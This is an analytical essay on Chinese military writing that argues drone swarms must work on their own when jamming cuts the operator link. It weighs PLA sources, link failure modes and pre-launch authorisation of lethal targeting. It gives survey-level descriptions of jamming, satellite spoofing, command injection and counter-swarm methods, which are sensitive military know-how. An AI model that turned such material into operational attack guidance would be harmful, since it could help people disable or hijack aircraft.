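# Jamming and the case for self-directed drone swarms in Chinese military writing

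## Operator links, swarms and the Chinese texts that discuss them

A drone swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with one another in flight. Drones flown by separate pilots are not a swarm, nor are light-show drones that each follow their own script. In *PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare*, a study from the American research organisation CNA, Ditter (2025) reports that Wang Yingxun, director of the Chinese Society of Aeronautics and Astronautics, makes a similar distinction. Wang considers the algorithms that coordinate a swarm much more complex than the "fixed script programs" of single drones.

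One person can direct many drones by radio because the drones settle part of the work among themselves, but an opponent can jam radio. A swarm that loses its operator's signals might fly home, circle until contact returns, carry on with its last order, or pick targets itself. Writers in and around China's People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party, have argued that such a swarm must be able to finish its mission alone. The strength of that argument depends partly on what a jammer cuts, and its value as evidence about the PLA depends on who made it and where.

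### The connections in a swarm

The operator link carries commands to the drones and sensor data, including video, back to the operator. Video needs much more radio capacity than the short commands, so a weakening link will usually lose the video first. The two directions can also fail separately, because jamming acts on receivers. Noise near the drones drowns out incoming commands, but their video may still reach a ground station many kilometres away, so the operator may see what the swarm is doing without being able to stop it. Noise near the ground station drowns out the video, but commands may still reach the drones, so the operator may be able to direct the swarm without seeing what it is about to hit.

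Drone-to-drone links are short-range connections that members of a swarm use to share positions, divide up tasks and avoid collisions. In some designs, one drone also uses these links to relay the operator's commands to the rest, so the whole swarm depends on that drone for contact with its operator.

A drone uses satellite navigation, such as the American GPS or the Chinese BeiDou, to calculate its position from satellite timing signals. This connection is separate from the operator link and carries no commands, so a drone that loses it can still take orders. The drone then has to estimate its position by other means, such as cameras or motion sensors, and an estimate from motion sensors alone becomes less accurate the longer the flight lasts.

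### Jamming and spoofing

Jamming means transmitting noise or signals so that a receiver cannot pick out the one it needs. *A Survey of UAV Communication Networks* (2026) distinguishes between constant jammers, which transmit all the time, reactive jammers, which start only after a genuine transmission has begun, and deceptive jammers, which pose as an authorised member of the network. The survey lists lost data packets, delays and an unstable control link as the results of jamming.

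Spoofing means sending false signals that a receiver accepts as real. False satellite navigation signals give a drone the wrong position, so it flies to the wrong place without any sign of a fault. *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles* (2025) describes related attacks on radio links, in which attackers alter messages between a drone and its ground station, inject false commands into the channel between drones, or record valid commands on one link and replay them on another. Encryption and authentication block many of these attacks, but an attacker may be able to force the equipment to use an older, weaker protocol.

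Spoofing is in one respect worse than jamming for a self-directed swarm. A drone can detect that commands have stopped arriving, and its designers can write a rule for that case, but a successful spoof does not trigger that rule. Spoofing remains a danger even without an operator, because the drones still depend on satellite signals and on messages from neighbouring drones.

A swarm that loses contact with its operator may well keep working, because its drones may still be able to communicate with each other. Links between drones can use different frequencies from the operator link. They are also harder to jam at the same transmission power, because a drone a few hundred metres away delivers a much stronger signal than an operator tens of kilometres away.

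Some jammers can disrupt several connections at once. Ditter cites a 2023 article about the war in Ukraine from *Small Arms*, a journal of the state-owned arms maker NORINCO. According to the article, Russia's REX-1 anti-drone gun suppresses GPS, BeiDou and the Russian and European equivalents, and also interferes with mobile-phone signals. A drone controlled over a mobile network would lose its orders and its satellite positioning together. Radio links between drones might still work if they used another band.

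*Anti-Jamming based on Null-Steering Antennas and Intelligent UAV Swarm Behavior* (2025) warns that one disrupted link between drones can cascade into a loss of communication across the swarm, causing disorganised flight or collisions. This is more likely when each drone passes messages only to the next in a chain, because one break splits the swarm in two. Messages can take another route if each drone has several neighbours in range.

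### Degraded, intermittent and lost links

"Jammed" can describe a link that is degraded, intermittent or lost, and how much control the operator keeps depends on which. A degraded link still carries messages, but fewer of them or later, so an operator may have no usable video and still be able to send a one-word order to abort. An intermittent link drops out and comes back, so the operator can confirm or cancel an attack whenever contact returns, provided that the drones wait. Only a lost link, which carries nothing for the rest of the mission, takes the human out of it altogether. An argument for self-direction that starts from complete loss therefore does not automatically justify it in the milder cases.

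Milder link disruptions are common even without an enemy. Drones on a joint reconnaissance task spread out to cover the ground, and *Latent Semantic State Estimation for Reliable Swarming of UAVs under Intermittent Connectivity* (2026) treats the resulting dropouts as something every such swarm must be designed for. Distance weakens the signal, reflections interfere with it at low altitude, and a sharp turn can point a narrow beam the wrong way. Each drone still has to keep a safe distance from neighbours whose messages have stopped, so it has to estimate where they are. It could stay coordinated by predicting everything its neighbours' sensors observe, but this requires too much computation as the swarm grows. *Interference management for UAV swarms* (2025), a Chinese review by Zhao, Tong and colleagues, adds that a large swarm causes some of its own problems. Its many links crowd the same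 spectrum, its sensor data arrive late and out of sync, and such faults accumulate across communication, sensing and control.

Simulation suggests that a swarm can survive partial loss of communication between its drones. *Shepherd Grid Strategy* (2025) simulated a group of interceptor drones that lost a rising share of the data packets they sent each other. When 20 to 40 per cent of packets were lost, 85 to 90 per cent of missions still succeeded, and at 60 per cent loss the success rate stayed above 80 per cent. The interceptors compensated by using stored formation settings and predicting where their target would go next. These figures cover only the links between drones, not the link to their operator. Scattered packet loss is also less severe than jamming that blocks every radio in an area.

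### Which Chinese texts carry authority

Most Chinese discussion of swarms falls under "intelligentized warfare", the PLA's name for a form of war shaped by artificial intelligence and unmanned systems. The PLA uses "form of war" to mean an era defined by its main military technology, and the intelligentized era follows the mechanized and information-centred ones. In October 2017 Xi Jinping, China's leader, called for the PLA to speed up "military intelligentization", and a large literature followed.

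That literature is very uneven in standing. Outside analysts commonly read it in something like the following order.

| Text | Who issues it | What a passage in it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Defence white papers | The Chinese government | Official policy, in general terms |
| *Science of Military Strategy* | The Academy of Military Sciences and, in a separate version, the National Defense University | The strategic thinking that the PLA teaches its senior officers |
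| *China Military Science* | The Academy of Military Sciences | Debate among military scholars |
| *PLA Daily* | The PLA, as its official newspaper | In a signed article, an argument that the editors thought fit to print |
| Technical journals | Universities, research institutes and arms makers | What engineers have studied, calculated or simulated |
| State television and company publicity | Broadcasters and manufacturers | What the state or the maker wants the public to see |

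War on the Rocks' *So You Want to Be a PLA Expert?* judges analysts by their choice of sources and fails anyone who ranks *Unrestricted Warfare*, a much-quoted 1999 book by two PLA colonels, above the *Science of Military Strategy*. The Academy of Military Science publishes a new version of the latter only about once every 15 years, and Jamestown Foundation's *China’s Evolving Perspectives on Network Warfare* calls the Academy's version "generally authoritative". This article on cyber operations also cautions that PLA officers who publish grand theories often speak only for themselves. The National Defense University revises its own version more often. That version is a core textbook for senior officers, and its August 2020 revision added material on intelligentization, according to Jamestown Foundation's *What I Learned From the PLA’s Latest Strategy Textbook*.

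*PLA Daily* is the source outsiders can most easily read too much into, because it is an official newspaper that often publishes unofficial opinions. *The China AI and Autonomy Report* (2022) summarises two of its articles on the human role in unmanned operations. In one, a researcher at the PLA's naval research academy argues that people will remain integral at every stage, from developing the technology to executing the operation. The other treats direct human control as an intermediate stage before a system in which humans supervise and can step in. The two positions are partly compatible, but a reader who found only one of the articles would form a different idea of what "the PLA" wants depending on which one it was.

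Technical journals are better evidence of what engineers are working on than of what commanders have decided. Their publishers also have products and research programmes to promote. In 2023 *Weapon*, another NORINCO journal, described China's progress on swarms as "quite encouraging" compared with America's, Ditter reports. Researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology were more sober in 2020, placing Chinese swarm research "in the theoretical research stage".

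Publicity needs the most careful reading, and it helps to distinguish between the types of link. The state-owned China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC) says that one person can control its 96-drone swarm. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026) quotes a 2026 state media video in which CETC engineers said that the drones can complete a mission together "even with zero signal". If "zero signal" means no operator link, the drones can still coordinate by radio and the claim is plausible. If it means no radio at all, each drone must rely on a stored plan and its own sensors, which makes working together far harder. The report finds that similar claims from China's civilian drone sector lend CETC's some credibility. That seems generous, because those claims are also untested and do little to confirm CETC's.

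A state television report from January 2026 raises the same difficulty. According to Rediff's *One operator, 200 drones* (2026), Xiang Xiaojia, a researcher at the National University of Defense Technology, told viewers that the drones form a swarm through "interconnection and autonomous negotiation" and that developers had tested an anti-jamming algorithm under electromagnetic interference. Drones need a working link between them to negotiate, so a test that disrupted only the operator's channel would have been much easier than one that also disrupted the links between drones.

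### What the most authoritative texts leave out

Chen and Stewart found in April 2025 that the most authoritative Chinese texts praise unmanned warfare without discussing the autonomy it needs. Less authoritative writers discuss autonomy instead, in newspapers and technical journals.

The omission may mean that the PLA has not made up its mind, that it has done so in classified documents, or that a strategy textbook is the wrong place for rules on what a drone does when its radio fails. An earlier CNA study, Pollpeter and Kerrigan's *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (2021), lends some support to the first explanation. It examined 52 articles from October 2017 to December 2020, three quarters of them from *PLA Daily* and another PLA-affiliated newspaper, *China Defense News*. Most of the writers wanted humans to stay in command, with only limited control of machines at the tactical level.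 A minority expected machines to replace people entirely as war became too fast and complex. Pollpeter and Kerrigan concluded that the PLA did not yet have an official understanding of what intelligentized warfare fundamentally is, and that doctrine would probably have to wait for one. Four years later, Ditter reported that PLA analysts agreed the new era had begun but were still debating which systems, weapons and doctrine it called for.

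Chinese officials do speak about human control in general terms. Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026) quotes the defence ministry's spokesperson, Jiang Bin, as saying in March 2026 that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control. Jiang was answering a question about American demands on technology companies, so the remark was partly a criticism of Washington. China uses similar language in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. However, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*, China would prohibit outright only weapons that have all five characteristics on its list, and would accept autonomy in others if human involvement is "appropriate". Neither Jiang's remark nor China's position at the United Nations settles whether a swarm is still under human control once its operator can no longer reach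 it.

The public record does not fully support the claim that "the PLA believes" swarms must fight without their operators. A sounder claim names the author, outlet and date, as McCauley (2026) does in *Achieving Victory Through Quantity* when discussing a *PLA Daily* article of 17 March 2026. The article proposes winning with large numbers of cheap drones and relies on Lanchester's square law, under which a force's fighting strength grows with the square of its size. McCauley presents this as a theorists' proposal that could influence procurement. The article also treats humans as critical for strategic judgment and for responding to sudden developments, some of which a swarm is likely to meet after losing its operator. When many officers make the same case in official newspapers, it is fair to infer that the PLA tolerates the idea and perhaps takes it seriously, but showing that the PLA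 has adopted it would require other evidence.

There is even less evidence about what units actually have. Nouwens (2025) judges in *AI and the PLA’s New Revolution in Military Affairs* that outsiders cannot accurately measure how far the PLA has built artificial intelligence into its current forces, because they lack systematic and reliable access to information.

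## The argument from jamming as PLA authors make it

The full argument is as follows. A capable enemy will contest the radio spectrum, so the operator link will fail, probably just when the swarm most needs orders. A swarm that stops or flies home when it loses contact is useless, so it must be able to finish its mission alone. Chinese military authors rarely make the whole argument in one place. Most state one premise and assume another, and some reach the conclusion without mentioning jamming.

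### Li Jiafu's small window

Li Jiafu made one of the more careful versions of the case in *China Military Science* in 2018. Li holds that a swarm needs only a small window of usable spectrum, because autonomous coordination covers the gaps. This is plausible because a remotely piloted drone must continuously receive commands and send back video, while drones that plan for themselves can manage with short messages giving a position or a task taken on. Between messages, each drone can act on the last information it received from the others. That information goes stale, so how long a gap the swarm can tolerate depends on the job. Drones searching separate strips of sea may not need to communicate for minutes, but drones trying to hit a ship from four sides in the same second can tolerate only very short gaps.

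Li credits American research, and American engineers were testing much the same idea. OODA Loop, a technology news site, describes a test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which drones shared information, divided up objectives and hit targets "with minimal communication", using short bursts of radio that got through the jamming. There is no evidence that Li had this test in mind, but Chinese engineers do follow such work. In their survey of how to test unmanned swarms, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2024) list the American programme on collaborative operations in a denied environment (拒止环境中协同作战), which ran from 2014 to 2020. A denied environment is one where an opponent prevents normal use of communications or satellite navigation.

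The borrowing goes well beyond Li. In *中國大陸無人機「集群作戰」發展之研究* (a study of China's development of drone swarm combat), two Taiwanese officers, Chen and Xu (2021), trace the Chinese concept to American proposals of the late 1990s. Agreement between Chinese and American authors that swarms must cope without their operators is therefore weaker support for that view than if they had reached it independently. American planners also worried about denied environments largely because of China and Russia. A Chinese author who adopts their argument also adopts their estimate of how well forces like the PLA can jam, which may not be a good guide to how well American forces can.

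### The enemy will contest the spectrum

Chinese authors accept this premise most readily, and much of the support for it comes from writing about how to defeat enemy swarms. In PLA Daily (2021), Yang Kai and Gao Qinglong describe the development of weapons for breaking up a swarm, destroying its network and cutting its links (破群、毁网、断链). They group these with attacks on the mother ships, vehicles and network nodes that a swarm depends on. They also cite Iran's capture of an American RQ-170 stealth drone in December 2011, which they attribute to electronic deception. Yet Yang and Gao do not argue that Chinese swarms must therefore work without links. When they praise swarms for surviving losses and for the autonomy of each drone, they do not mention jamming.

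Chen and Xu collected similar Chinese proposals for attacking drone swarms. Powerful ground jammers would stop a swarm from receiving or sending orders. Electronic warfare aircraft would fly close and cut the drones' links with one another and with the command centre. Attackers might also inject commands or viruses into the swarm's network to capture the drones or make them destroy themselves. The Chinese writers consider a swarm an easy target for these methods because its signals are weak, its network is open, and small, cheap drones have little protection against electromagnetic attack.

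PLA researchers have also studied the problem technically. Liu, He and colleagues (2019), in *无人机“蜂群”的蜂拥涌现行为识别与抑制机理* (on recognising and suppressing swarming behaviour), treat coordinated flight as a pattern that emerges when each drone follows a few simple rules. The team, which includes researchers from the PLA's Army Engineering University, its Naval Command College and the Academy of Military Sciences, modelled when jamming makes those rules fail and simulated how the strength and timing of the jamming affected the result. Their stated purpose was to offset the advantage that swarms give an opponent. Wu, Qi and Xie (2025), in *Research on Anti-UAV Cluster Technology*, written at the PLA's Unit 63893, reviewed ways to counter swarms and how to combine them in one defensive system.

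If the PLA expects to jam other militaries' drone swarms, it can reasonably expect them to jam its own. But the counter-swarm literature also poses a problem for advocates of self-directed swarms. A swarm that no longer needs its operator usually still needs its drones to talk to each other, and Chinese researchers on the defensive side hope to break these links too. Both groups could be right in different situations, since an aircraft flying near a swarm may be able to jam short links that a ground station 30 kilometres away cannot. But an author cannot reasonably assume that only American swarms are vulnerable to this kind of jamming.

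Engineers working on China's own swarms seem aware of this. In *Secure communication technologies for UAV swarm*, a survey written partly by staff of a China Electronics Technology Group institute, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) warn that a swarm's coordination, communication, authentication and identification are all exposed to attack in the open and changing electromagnetic environment where it operates. In *Key Technologies for Loitering Munition Swarm Systems*, Zou, Chang and colleagues (2026) review swarms of drones that circle over an area and then dive onto a target. They list 弱信息联通 (weak information connectivity) and 弱算力资源 (weak computing resources) among the conditions that such swarms must cope with in real combat. These two conditions are hard to handle together because poor links call for more processing on board each drone, and a small expendable munition has little room or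 power for it.

Some advocates argue for swarms without mentioning that the enemy may jam them. In *无人机蜂群作战的几点思考* (some thoughts on drone swarm combat), Luo, Wu and Wang (2019) of the PLA's Unit 66133 make a full case for swarms based on low cost, small radar signatures and weight of numbers. They treat jamming as something the swarm does to the enemy.

### The link will fail at the decisive moment

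Much less of the Chinese writing defends this premise. Zhang Yan and Wang Le (2021) come closest in *当无人机拥有群体智能,会有怎样的作战优势?* (what advantages do drones gain in combat when they have collective intelligence?), a *PLA Daily* article that the news site Huanqiu reposted in September 2021. They describe what happens when an enemy damages the link between a swarm and its ground command centre, but they do not say how likely this is or when in a mission to expect it.

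The link is more likely to fail late in the flight, because defenders usually place jammers near whatever they are defending. A swarm on its attack run therefore gets closer to the jammer and further from its operator. Signal strength in open air falls with the square of the distance, so if both transmit at the same power, a jammer 2 kilometres away reaches the drone 400 times as strongly as an operator 40 kilometres away. Directional antennas, frequency-hopping and relay drones can offset a large part of that disadvantage, so the link won't always fail near the target. It will often work for most of the journey, and an operator may have had a good view of the area, and a chance to approve or cancel the attack, only minutes before losing contact.

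In Zou and colleagues' review, "weak connectivity" means a degraded link, and Li's small window is an intermittent one. The case for leaving everything to the swarm depends mainly on a complete loss of the link, which neither phrase describes.

Yang and Gao write in PLA Daily that unmanned operations must have (必须得到) support from sensors in space, on land and at sea. Without it, unmanned forces cannot locate the enemy or lock onto targets accurately. This creates a further difficulty that Yang and Gao do not mention. A swarm could receive some of that support before launch, as maps or target images, but jamming that cut it off from its operator would also cut off any updates, which matter most when the target is mobile. The swarm would then have to find its target on its own, with less of the information it needs to do so.

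### A swarm that loses contact is useless

Zhang and Wang state this premise most plainly, but they apply it to only one of their three types of drone group. In a "pseudo-swarm" (伪集群), people on the ground fly the drones separately, and the drones exchange no information. In a centralised swarm, a ground command centre controls every drone, and again the drones do not communicate with each other. In a distributed swarm, there is no central controller, and the drones coordinate by sharing information directly. If the enemy breaks a centralised swarm's ground link, they write, the whole swarm goes out of control and loses its ability to fight (丧失作战能力). They conclude that distributed swarms are the main direction for development.

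This is close to true by definition for the centralised type. If the ground station does all the processing and the drones cannot communicate with each other, cutting them off from the ground leaves nothing to coordinate them. The remedy is a swarm whose drones can coordinate among themselves. Such a swarm might continue an attack or hold formation at a safe distance until contact returns, and Zhang and Wang's premise gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

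Their combat example also gives the argument little support. They report that in 2018 Syrian opposition forces sent 13 fixed-wing drones in a centralised swarm against a Russian air base. Russian forces used electronic warfare and weapons fire, capturing six drones and shooting down the other seven. The seven shootdowns provide no evidence about command links. The six captures might have resulted from the loss of a command link, but false satellite navigation signals could have had the same effect, and a distributed swarm that relies on satellite navigation is also vulnerable to those.

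Their distributed swarm still depends partly on a centre. They want engineers to copy several animal behaviours, including that of the wolf pack, in which a leader tracks the prey and the others follow. A lead drone with better sensors would track the target and plot the route, and the rest would hold their positions relative to the leader. If the followers cannot take over from the leader, an enemy who jams or destroys it achieves much of what cutting the ground link would have achieved.

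Luo and colleagues put more weight on resilience. They describe the swarm's network as 无中心, without a centre, so it can carry on after random losses. By losses, though, they mean drones that the enemy puts out of action, which is a different problem from losing links. If a defender shoots down ten drones out of a hundred, the other ninety can close the gap, but a jammer that covers the whole area can isolate all hundred at once. The Chinese literature that Chen and Xu summarise tends to treat the two problems as one, saying that the swarm regroups and continues when the enemy jams or destroys some of its drones. That is believable when jamming catches a few drones at the edge of the formation, but when it covers the whole formation, the argument assumes that the swarm can still regroup, which is the point in dispute.

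A swarm that turns back may still have been useful, depending on its mission. Reconnaissance drones can bring their recordings home. Decoys may already have served their purpose if the defenders switched on their radars and fired expensive missiles at them. The premise that turning back makes a swarm useless is strongest for one-way attack drones, which cannot return and may get only one chance. Even so, Luo and colleagues put the average price of a small swarm drone at $1,000 to $10,000, so a hundred would cost between $100,000 and $1 million. An army used to the price of cruise missiles could tolerate that loss and launch a second swarm. The failed attack would matter more to an army with a narrow window for a decisive strike.

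### Speed, numbers and radio silence

Several Chinese texts that seem to support the argument from jamming reach its conclusion through other arguments. The differences matter in practice because each argument leaves the operator with different options.

| Reason for self-direction | State of the operator link | What the operator can still do | When direct control could resume |
|---|---|---|---|
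| Jamming | Degraded, intermittent or lost | Anything from sending short orders to nothing | When contact returns |
| Speed | Working, but slower than events | Set limits in advance, and abort if there is time | When the pace slackens |
| Too many drones per operator | Working | Choose targets and tasks for groups of drones | At any time, for a few drones |
| Radio silence | Switched off by choice, at least from the drones' side | Send a recall that silent drones can still hear | When hiding no longer matters |

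In *Dominating the Battlefield* (2024), Zhao Xiangang and Su Yanqin say that intelligent unmanned systems can strike "without relying on rear control, based on operational authority given beforehand". The article appeared in *People's Navy*, the official newspaper of China's navy, and the US Naval War College published an English translation. The reasoning around that line is about speed rather than jamming. Valuable targets appear suddenly and briefly, and a drone that decides for itself avoids the delay of sending data to the rear and waiting for a reply. Some of that delay would remain even with a perfect, unjammable link, especially the time a human takes to think.

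Their examples give their argument little support. One is the killing of the Iranian commander Qassem Soleimani in January 2020 by an American MQ-9 drone, which they call semi-intelligent. A human crew flies the MQ-9 remotely, so the case shows that a remotely controlled drone can hit a fleeting target when intelligence is good. Another is a palm-sized attack robot called "Killer Bee", which they say was on display at a United Nations weapons meeting in November 2017. The description closely matches the fictional drone in *Slaughterbots*, a short film that campaigners against autonomous weapons showed at that meeting.

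A commentary in PLA Daily (2020) uses the same premise about speed as a warning. It imagines a fully automated battlefield where artificial intelligence picks out targets from missile silos to aircraft carriers as soon as war begins. Humans might supervise decisions far less, or even withdraw (退出) from them, at every level from tactics to strategy. With less time to respond, each side would be more tempted to strike first. Yang and Gao, writing fourteen months later, are much more relaxed. They expect the human's work in the loop to shrink greatly as the technology improves, and they too do not attribute this to jamming. They also think humans and unmanned systems working together will remain the most effective arrangement for a long time.

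The argument from numbers covers two ideas that authors often treat as one. The first is that one person cannot pay attention to a hundred drones well enough to pilot them all. Huanqiu's *大规模、全自主!我国无人机蜂群战力硬核盘点*, a piece on China's swarm capabilities, compares one technician's control of CETC's 96-drone Atlas swarm to holding nearly a hundred kites on one string. The comparison works only if the string holds, and the argument from attention likewise assumes a working link to the drones, whereas the argument from jamming assumes that the link is broken.

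An operator's limited attention also justifies less autonomy than it first seems to. An operator who had to approve one action by each of 96 drones every minute would have about 0.6 seconds for each. But an operator who approves only attacks has to make decisions about targets, which may be few. In the exercise Huanqiu describes, the strike area contained three similar-looking targets, and the swarm's main task was to hit the one representing a command vehicle. One person with a picture of all three could have chosen the target, and the swarm could then have worked out which drones to send.

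The second idea is mass. Luo and colleagues start from saturation attack, in which many missiles arrive from different directions at almost the same time. They trace the method to a Soviet naval commander in the 1980s and argue that swarms make it affordable. They also argue that a swarm could precisely select the targets to strike (精确选择打击目标) and divide the attacks among its members. Jamestown Foundation's *Swarms at War* shows that the PLA's interest in saturation attacks by semi-autonomous or fully autonomous swarms was already established in 2017, before Li's article appeared. But saturation does not require much autonomy. Zhang and Wang cite US Navy simulations in which groups of eight separately controlled drones attacked a ship's Aegis defences without coordinating, and an average of 2.8 drones got through.

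**Radio silence.** Any drone that transmits may give away its position. Chen and Xu found that Chinese authors count silence in flight among a swarm's advantages. As with jamming, the operator stops hearing from the drones, but the commander chooses silence and can end it. The drones send no video, but their receivers still work, so the commander could broadcast an order to turn back. Unlike the loss of an operator link, strict silence also stops the drones from communicating with each other, which is a severe drawback. A silent swarm has to rely on a plan made before launch and on what each drone can see of its neighbours.

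Authors often combine these reasons. In the Chinese writing that Chen and Xu survey, authors argue that swarms are hard to defeat because they are silent, small and able to keep operating under jamming. State television similarly combined two claims in early 2026. According to 3DTested's *China reveals 200-strong AI drone swarm*, the broadcast claimed that one soldier can control 200 drones and that the drones keep cooperating after they lose contact with their operator. Both claims may be true, but not at the same moment, because the soldier can't control the drones once the link is lost.

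One way to tell which reason an author relies on is to consider what they would want once the jamming stops. Someone who wants autonomy only because of jamming should want the operator to take over again, while someone who thinks humans are too slow will want the swarm to carry on alone even with a good signal. Zhao and Su's reasoning about delay puts them nearer the second position.

### From flying alone to attacking alone

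If the enemy jams the operator link and turning back would waste the mission, the drones should be able to navigate, keep apart, share out tasks and replace lost members without help from the ground. The argument extends fairly easily to letting the swarm strike a fixed target chosen before launch, such as a runway or a bridge, since cruise missiles have long done this without further instructions after launch.

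Jamming alone does not justify an attack on a target that the swarm finds after losing contact. An author must also argue that the swarm should act on its own identification of the target rather than wait for a human to confirm it. Jamming explains why a human cannot confirm the target now, but not why the attack cannot wait or why the swarm's judgment is good enough. If anything, jamming makes that judgment worse, because it can deprive the drones of outside information and of each other's observations.

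Li proposes that drones coordinate when a little spectrum becomes available from time to time. They could also use it to request permission to fire, since a yes or no takes up hardly any capacity. The human would need something to judge by, and although live video might not fit, a single compressed image of the target could. A commander who accepts everything Li claims about spectrum could therefore still order the swarm to find targets, send one picture at the next opportunity and hold fire until an answer comes.

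The target may have moved by then, which is a serious objection, especially for mobile missile launchers or ships. But this objection relies on the argument from speed. The case for autonomous attack on targets found in flight needs both arguments, because jamming explains why the human is absent and speed explains why the swarm cannot wait for the human to return. The argument from speed does not apply to slow or stationary targets. Better antennas, relays, and the fibre-optic cables that some drones in Ukraine trail behind them each reduce the number of missions in which jamming cuts the swarm off from its operator.

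Chinese authors mostly cross this gap without comment. Zhang and Wang argue carefully for information-sharing among drones, then list the abilities it should soon bring: detecting, perceiving, identifying, communicating and attacking. They list attack with the rest, although it is the only one that cannot be undone. Luo and colleagues say that a swarm fights autonomously as people programmed it beforehand (按照预先编程要求), and later that it selects its own targets. These statements are compatible if the programme defines what counts as a target, but Luo and colleagues do not explain who writes that definition or how narrow it has to be.

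Engineers outside the PLA have applied the idea to the attack itself. DroneXL (2026), a trade news site, reports that a team at Northwestern Polytechnical University simulated a swarm that could keep hunting after an enemy had jammed its radios and blinded its cameras. The team's paper, published in May 2026 in China's leading aeronautics journal, gives a kill rate of 100 per cent. DroneXL is heavily sceptical of the figure and finds the underlying method, which lets drones reason about the battlefield for themselves, more interesting. Even if the figure is accurate, it measures only the share of intended targets destroyed, not how often a swarm in that condition would mistake a bus or a friendly vehicle for a target. Anyone deciding whether to let the swarm attack would most want to know that error rate.

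Of these authors, Zhao and Su come closest to supplying the missing step with their "operational authority given beforehand". In their account, a human approves the attack in advance. Whether that approval means much depends on how precisely the person described the target and how long before the attack they gave it. For the fleeting targets that interest Zhao and Su, that person would not know where the target would appear or what would be next to it.

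## Deciding before launch what a swarm may do

While the operator link works, a commander can put off the hardest decisions until the target appears on a screen. If the argument from jamming is right, the link may have failed by then, so the commander has to decide before launch, or at the latest before the link fails. Zhao and Su call this "operational authority given beforehand". Christopher Sharman, the director of the institute that published the English translation, introduced their article as showing that intelligent systems gain flexibility by "eliminating the need for command and control". That goes further than Zhao and Su's phrase, under which the commander still gives orders but has to give all of them in advance, and so has to foresee what an operator would otherwise have dealt with in flight.

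### In, on and outside the loop

Li Jiafu, who argued that a swarm needs only a small window of spectrum, also distinguishes three roles for the human. A human in the loop controls the drones. A human on the loop supervises while the drones do most of the work, but must still intervene for a strike to go ahead. When the human is outside the loop, the machine acts on its own understanding of the commander's intent.

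Western writers often use "on the loop" more loosely, for a weapon that attacks unless its supervisor stops it. Hua Ji's account of human-machine operations involves a related idea, "command by intervention", in which the commander lets the machines carry out a task and steps in when something needs to change. The term leaves unclear whether the machines need approval to attack or may attack unless the commander objects. This difference matters little until the communications link fails and the commander can neither approve an attack nor stop one.

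Suppose a supervised swarm finds a missile launcher and asks for permission to attack, but enemy jamming blocks the reply. The swarm holds fire if it needs approval, but attacks if it only has to wait for a veto, because the person who could have stopped it can't reach it. In both cases the human is no longer on the loop. Li's definition requires approval, so a commander who chooses that role and expects jamming must either accept that the swarm may never fire or put the human outside the loop.

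Engineers could build a swarm that keeps a human on the loop while the link lasts and operates without one afterwards. This would preserve supervision on missions where the enemy does not jam. But it would let the enemy choose when the human drops out, and the commander would still have to prepare complete instructions before launch, because the swarm could lose contact in the first minute.

A degraded or intermittent link leaves the operator more control than a lost one, since the drones can still send a request and wait for a reply. A link that fails in only one direction is more likely to mislead the operator, whose display may look normal even though a veto no longer reaches the drones.

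### Which decisions the machine would take

Yuan Yun and two co-authors at the Academy of Military Sciences divided command into tactics, campaigns and strategy in *PLA Daily* in April 2019, and gave artificial intelligence a smaller part at each higher level, according to Iida in *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*. At the strategic level, humans keep control of personnel, of when fighting starts and ends, and of weapons that could cause mass casualties. At the campaign level, commanders could hand over part of the planning, the assignment of duties and the selection of targets. Artificial intelligence would have the central role at the tactical level, where Yuan and colleagues place both the choice of targets and the permission to attack.

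In a strike swarm, the decisions handed to the machine therefore include the decision to kill. Yuan and colleagues justify this by the need to react quickly, and cite air defence, missile defence and network defence as examples. In air and missile defence, the threat comes towards a place that the weapon is guarding, so its speed and direction help to identify it. Speed and direction are much less helpful to a swarm searching enemy territory for vehicles, because most of the vehicles it sees will not be attacking anything.

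Even in tactical operations, Yuan and colleagues want humans to command directly when the matter is politically sensitive, the operation has special objectives or the environment is complex. Heavy jamming seems to make an environment complex, and the PLA has long used the phrase "complex electromagnetic environment" for roughly that condition. If the exception for complex environments covers jamming, it requires direct human command exactly when an operator can't provide it. A commander could then meet the requirement only by keeping the swarm on the ground or forbidding it to attack once it loses contact.

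Their rule that humans decide at the strategic level when combat ends is also a problem, because a swarm that has lost contact with its operator will not receive a ceasefire order. If its permission to attack has no expiry time, a tactical system can prolong a war that the political leadership has decided to end.

Much of the other Chinese writing on command assumes that people and machines can communicate. Iida describes a proposal by Xu Chunlei and colleagues for a "command brain" in which humans and machines make decisions together. Li Minghai of the National Defense University imagines a "cloud brain" that connects dispersed units and quickly reconfigures its network after a cyberattack. This approach responds to electronic attack by repairing the connection rather than learning to operate without it. Li Minghai also thinks that advances could eventually allow machines to make even strategic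 decisions without human involvement, a step that Yuan and colleagues reject. Zhang Long, in the same *People's Navy* series as Zhao and Su, expects a complete change in "the human-centered control and decision-making model" but maintains that soldiers and ordinary people will still decide the outcome of a war. These works don't cover what instructions a commander should write for a swarm that will be out of contact for its last ten minutes.

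### What the commander has to settle

Pre-mission authorization is human approval, before launch, of a swarm's targets and of where, when and under what conditions it may act. For a strike mission, whoever gives that approval has to settle at least six questions, some of which PLA authors discuss much more than others.

| To settle before launch | What PLA authors say about it |
|---|---|
| Which types of target the swarm may attack | Discussed, but loosely. Yuan and colleagues let machines select targets, and Luo and colleagues say that people program the swarm beforehand. They do not say how narrow the description must be. |
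| Where it may attack | Touched on. Zhao and Su send drones to cruise over "important mission areas", which are places to search rather than limits on attack. |
| When its permission ends | Not discussed. Zhao and Su write about how briefly a target can be hit, which is a different matter. |
| What it must never attack | Not discussed. The nearest thing is Yuan and colleagues' exception for politically sensitive operations. |
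| What it does when the link fails | Half discussed. Li Jiafu, and Zhang and Wang, explain how a swarm can keep working, but not whether it may keep attacking. |
| When it must abort | Not discussed for a swarm that nobody can reach. |

The PLA may well have rules on what a swarm may do in classified regulations, or may leave them to the staff who plan each mission. In public, Chinese military writers who argue for swarms that can operate without a communications link say much more about why a swarm should carry on than about what should make it stop. Zhao and Su, for example, describe tiny drones inside an enemy headquarters first destroying equipment and then killing "key or core personnel", without mentioning anyone who would be off limits.

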